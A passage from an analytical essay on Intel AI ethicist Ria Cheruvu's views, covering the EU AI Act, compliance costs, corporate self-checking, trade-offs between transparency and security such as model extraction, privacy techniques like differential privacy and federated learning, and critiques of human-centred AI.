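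She also criticized committees dominated by engineers, because they write definitions that the public and regulators struggle to follow. She added that lawyers and philosophers can work in isolation too.

Bringing in more disciplines may not settle the disagreement over facial recognition. Cheruvu described the dispute over whether to ban it altogether but didn't take a side. She said that some uses don't seem morally right to many people, and she wanted society to act early. She thought society wouldn't come to regret the technology because so many people were already discussing it, but discussion alone doesn't stop companies from selling it. The Act takes a middle course. It bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for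 missing people.

### Does the process slow innovation?

In 2023 Cheruvu argued that innovation is about improving people's lives, so respecting human rights and knowing why you are using a technology are part of it. She accepted that reviews take time and that time to market is important, but said the review process is "not a hindrance" if a company designs it to be efficient, with minimum requirements and room to adapt.

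The "if" makes this claim hard to test, because whenever a process caused delays, she could say the company hadn't streamlined it enough. Her own experience also counts against the claim. When she admitted in 2022 to publishing research without its data, she said that researchers may want to avoid a lengthy review and get their results out before someone else does.

The costs depend heavily on what a company already has in place. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI law, the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system, which is about €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these add 5 to 9 per cent. But a supporting study estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, more than the AI system. A company of Intel's size can spread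 that over many products, unlike a start-up with only one. These forecasts were made before lawmakers settled the final rules.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues (2022) studied the Google Play store in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They found that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, led about a third of available apps to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half. A legal mandate is less targeted than the internal process Cheruvu has in mind, and some of the lost apps may have been ones that misused data. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that safeguards generally do no harm to innovation.

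Her claim is most plausible for problems that are easy to fix early. Testing a soap dispenser on more people before production takes less time than recalling it. Her claim is weakest when the review finds that the product shouldn't exist, because streamlining won't get that product to market.

### Can a company check itself?

Research suggests that a formal process can have little effect on products. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and colleagues studied technology workers responsible for building ethics into products. They found that companies' practices and results often did not match their policies. The workers struggled to get attention in organisations focused on product launches, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also cut the workers off from the colleagues and knowledge they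 relied on. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Cheruvu hopes to turn ethics into numbers, which is a response to the difficulty with metrics but doesn't address the other problems. Reorganisation is an obvious concern at a company that lost more than a fifth of its workforce in a year.

Cheruvu told 2B Bolder that she had never faced discrimination at Intel and that people there had welcomed her and let her push back on assumptions. Her account is worth something, but she was still working there when she gave it, and she was a celebrated employee who appeared on stage with the chief executive. An unknown engineer who wanted to stop a launch might be treated differently.

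Documents can also become a formality. In *What's documented in AI?*, Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani, Xinyu Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often neglected those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The first two would help a buyer judge whether to trust the model. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, downloads tended to rise. This gives some support to Cheruvu's view that good practice and commercial success can go together.

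Large companies don't necessarily do better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2025), scored leading AI developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though the researchers also changed the questions and the set of companies. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do.

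Cheruvu told Mashable in 2024 that users can take on only so much responsibility, that developers and providers must carry their share, and that regulation protects people's rights "to a certain extent". In the supermarket, that would mean the supplier documents and tests its cameras, and the law protects shoppers and cashiers without relying on the supplier's goodwill. She has said much less about who should check that the supplier did the work.

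## What does she say happens when ethical aims conflict?

Cheruvu warns that the information outsiders need to check a supplier's work can also help someone attack the system. She described this and several other conflicts between ethical aims in her interviews with Intel and in a journal article. She usually explains how a conflict arises more clearly than how to settle it.

### Explanations that help attackers

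Cheruvu told Intel in 2021 that making a system easier to interpret also lets attackers learn more about it. Her main example was model extraction. Even if a company keeps its model on its own servers and only lets customers send inputs and receive answers, an attacker can collect enough of these pairs to train a second model that behaves much like the first. Documentation that names the type of network helps the attacker, and so do confidence scores, because "87 per cent sure this is a cat" reveals more than "cat". The attacker gets a product that someone else paid to develop, and can practise fooling the copy without the company noticing.

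Honest users may have good reasons to want the same details. A rejected loan applicant might ask for the model's score to find out how close they came to approval. The company could give only the main reason for the refusal, but then the applicant still wouldn't know how close they were.

Disclosing details about synthetic data causes a similar problem. Suppose a bank trains a system to spot forged signatures, using forgeries that a program generated. An auditor would want to know how the program made them, to judge whether they resemble real ones. A forger could use the same description to look for styles the program left out. In her 2022 interview with Intel, Cheruvu said that security teams raise such objections immediately, even when the data contain nothing sensitive and the only question is whether they match the real world.

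In 2021 she suggested that society might value ethics more than security, because security is part of ethics. But in that case, an explanation that exposes patients' records serves one ethical aim but undermines another, and putting ethics first doesn't determine which should take priority.

Giving people different amounts of detail would be more useful. The refused applicant could get a reason, an independent auditor could examine the data and model in confidence, and the public could read the auditor's conclusions. Cheruvu comes close to this when she talks about keeping users informed while distinguishing them from attackers. Distinguishing them is difficult because attackers can pose as ordinary users, and ordinary users also behave unexpectedly. *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022), an insurance case study, argues that current approaches do too little to catch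 and manage unexpected behaviour by the different groups that use AI systems and their explanations.

### Personal data and personal service

Another of Cheruvu's examples from 2021 was a walk-in kiosk that takes a person's health details and recommends a medicine. Some users might agree to send their data to a server, others might refuse, and some might later want theirs removed. A company that collected nothing would protect everyone's privacy, but she pointed out that its models might then lack the data to tailor products to people's needs.

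Letting each person choose doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose 500 younger and 500 older people use the kiosk, and 400 of the younger group but only 100 of the older group agree to share their data. The model would have four times as many younger people to learn from, and would probably serve older people worse.

Cheruvu discussed three techniques that could help. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation, so that the result would be nearly as likely with or without any one person's data. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of results S,

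P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S),

where M is the noisy calculation and ε is a number the developer chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε at 0.5, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65.

If the kiosk company wanted to publish how many of its users have diabetes, a standard way to meet this condition would be to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is 2. An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 400 but could badly distort a count of 4. The protection therefore reduces accuracy most for small groups, which are already the hardest to test for bias.

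Cheruvu said developers also have to decide where to put the noise, for example in the data or in the model's weights. She stressed that each person's contribution becomes small but not zero. That may not satisfy someone who has asked the company to delete their data.

Unlearning is meant to reduce the contribution of a person's record to zero. The simplest method is to retrain the model without the record, which takes a lot of computing if the model is large. A second method, which takes less, is to divide, say, 10,000 records into ten equal parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. When someone withdraws, the company retrains only the model that used their record, on 999 records instead of 9,999. Cheruvu thought unlearning might become a competitor to differential privacy, and the only drawback she mentioned was that few people knew of it. Another is that each model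 in the second method learns from only a tenth of the data, so it may be less accurate. Unlearning also can't remove a copy that an attacker has already extracted.

Federated learning leaves the data where they are. Each kiosk trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. If a kiosk with 100 records would raise one of the model's weights by 0.2 and a kiosk with 300 would raise it by 0.6, the server raises it by 0.5, because the second kiosk's change counts three times as much. Cryptography can stop the server from reading any single kiosk's changes.

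Cheruvu wanted to combine federated learning with differential privacy, encryption that allows calculations on scrambled data, and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. This is sensible because, with federated learning alone, the finished model can still reveal something about the records used to train it.

These techniques limit who can learn about an individual, but they don't settle whether anyone should collect the data. With her hard-hat cameras, for example, federated learning could keep the footage at the building site, but the manager who wants to police breaks is there too and could compare the footage with the shift roster.

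The employer could keep only the alerts about missing hats and delete everything else. That would make it much harder to police workers' breaks, but nobody could use the footage to investigate an accident or to find out whether the cameras miss some workers' hats more often than others'. Cheruvu used the case to show that ethical principles now intersect, and didn't say which should take priority.

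### The robot in the mall and the dishonest patient

People also treat AI systems in ways their designers didn't expect. Cheruvu (2022) addressed such problems in *Unconventional Concerns for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, published in the July issue of the journal *Computer*. In the interview that Intel published that October, she summarised an "opinionated paper" of hers without naming it. It is almost certainly this one, because she used the phrase "unconventional concern".

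Her first case came from robotics. Researchers had put a robot in a shopping mall, where children blocked its way, said bad things to it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model of when such abuse occurs and combined it with a simulator of how pedestrians move, so the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. When they tried this in a real mall, the abuse became less frequent.

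As Cheruvu recalled, the robot escaped towards parents, whom it identified by their height. Height is a crude proxy for age, and a robot that avoided short people would also avoid some adults, including many wheelchair users. Protecting the robot could therefore introduce the kind of bias she warns about elsewhere. Taller people aren't always safe either. Nishiwaki (2024), in a paper on robots that express anger, cites studies in which adults abused robots.

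The second case is a patient who tricks a medication monitor into recording a dose they haven't taken. Cheruvu thinks most people would help such a system, for instance by turning on a light or holding the bottle at a certain angle, and she mentioned a colleague's survey that suggested the same. In return, they would expect something like the small manual she recommends. But the manual would also help the dishonest patient, so transparency conflicts with security even when the "attacker" is the person the system is meant to serve. A doctor who trusted the false record and saw that the patient's blood pressure was still high might prescribe a stronger dose.

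When her interviewer asked whether humans would one day have to worry about how they treat machines, Cheruvu said yes. She called AI systems "amplifiers", meaning that what someone does to a system affects the people who trust it. For example, a patient who deceives an AI monitor also deceives their doctor and family. Her reasoning doesn't depend on AI being conscious, which she thought was not close.

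This is convincing in the patient's case, because the harm is easy to trace. It is weaker in the robot's case, since kicking it gives nobody false information. The children may damage someone's property or frighten other shoppers, but those harms don't depend on anyone trusting the robot. The children might also learn to be violent towards people, though she offered no evidence for that in the interview.

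Her argument also doesn't show that deceiving an AI system is always wrong. Suppose a worker hangs a hard hat on a hook so the cameras record them at their post during a break. This makes the site's safety records less reliable, which could harm colleagues. But the employer has turned a safety system into a way of timing breaks, perhaps without asking anyone. Whether the worker has done wrong depends partly on whether that monitoring was legitimate, which her argument doesn't cover.

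### Pushing readers out of a filter bubble

For her master's degree, Cheruvu researched confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe. She told Intel that she did this research "with Google", which could mean that Google was a partner or that she studied its services.

Many recommendation systems find readers with similar habits and show each of them what the others have read. Someone who opposes a new airport may then see mostly articles by other opponents, which is known as a filter bubble. Cheruvu's project sorted articles by topic, without regard to the reader, and grouped those that argued for the same thesis. All the articles against the airport would be in one group and all those in favour in another. The project drew on other research that displayed opinions along a spectrum, with the reader's own at one side and the others next to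 it.

Because this method doesn't need personal data, it avoids the conflict between privacy and personalisation. But Cheruvu left open a question about readers' freedom. The system may still reinforce their bias if they can click on their own side and ignore the rest, but it forces other views on them if those views pop up whatever they do. She also asked whether it would make more sense to have no such technology.

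Cheruvu leaned towards pushing readers to see other views. She admitted that "forcing" sounded "kind of horrendous", but she thought that people would find it very hard to leave their bubbles unaided and that society needs some shared understanding. A service could compromise by showing other views by default and letting readers switch them off, though the most biased readers might be the first to do so. Someone would also have to decide which views to include. An article that falsely reports that the airport has been cancelled, for example, shouldn't be included just because people believe it. Cheruvu described the method but not whether it changed what anyone read or thought, so she had little basis for overriding readers' choices.

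### Which humans should AI centre on?

By November 2024, Cheruvu was putting more emphasis on users' control. She called for consent and control over personal data, and told Mashable that developers should be able to remove data from models. Her position on consent was firmer than in 2021, when she weighed it against a company's need for data. A strict consent rule would settle that conflict in favour of privacy, but some products would be less well tailored.

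She said there are many areas in which more AI development makes no sense to her. She didn't name them, but suggested that some of the work might belong with creators and artists. She also said that people who work in AI are very cautious about adopting a new tool unless they think it is useful, while everyone else gets the hype.

User control has long been central to the case for human-centered AI. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recalls a 1997 debate with Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes wanted software agents to take the initiative based on knowledge of their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control their devices. Cheruvu's 2024 position is close to Shneiderman's. A news service that shows people opposing views whether they want them or not is harder to reconcile with Cheruvu's position.

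One critic applied the philosopher Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* to 20 texts on human-centred AI, and rejected the claim that AI development has yet to centre on humans. No developers seem to call themselves "machine-centred", and those who value technical ingenuity may care about people too. Anyone who calls some values more "human" than others needs a definition of the human, and people have often used such definitions to exclude or oppress others.

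The soap dispenser supports part of this criticism. Its makers designed it for human hands, but it didn't work for all of them. Still, much of Cheruvu's advice holds because it is specific. A company can test a product on different groups, or ask for consent before using someone's data, without a theory of human nature.

Two of the critic's other objections apply to her more directly. Advocates of human-centered AI often want people to use it to enhance their minds, and the critic fears that society might come to value people less if they refuse. In 2022 Cheruvu welcomed AI as a possible extension of the mind, a "second backup" for people's thinking, and didn't discuss people who might not want this. The critic also doubts that more human control will reduce harmful bias. Cheruvu's account of how annotators and data scientists introduce bias partly supports this doubt.

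Critics also say these advocates treat a future full of AI as inevitable. That criticism doesn't fit Cheruvu well, because she questions whether some AI should exist.

Other writers want to improve the idea of human-centered AI. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025) argues that all AI involves human thought, and that hiding this makes it harder to put humans at the centre. The medication monitor is a small example, because it works partly through the effort of patients who adjust the light and the bottle. *A plea for inhuman centred AI* (2024) draws on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard for a broader view of people that includes their vulnerability. Before trying to make the monitor harder to fool, designers who took that view might ask why a patient would lie about taking medicine. The patient may be afraid to mention side effects, for example.

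*Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) identifies individualism as one of five traits in how prominent texts portray people. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, it argues that the field should pay more attention to political life. This usefully adds to Cheruvu's emphasis on empowering users and asking for their consent. On the building site, a consent form would give each worker little control if they could lose their job for refusing to sign. The workers might do better to negotiate together over what the cameras record and who can see it.
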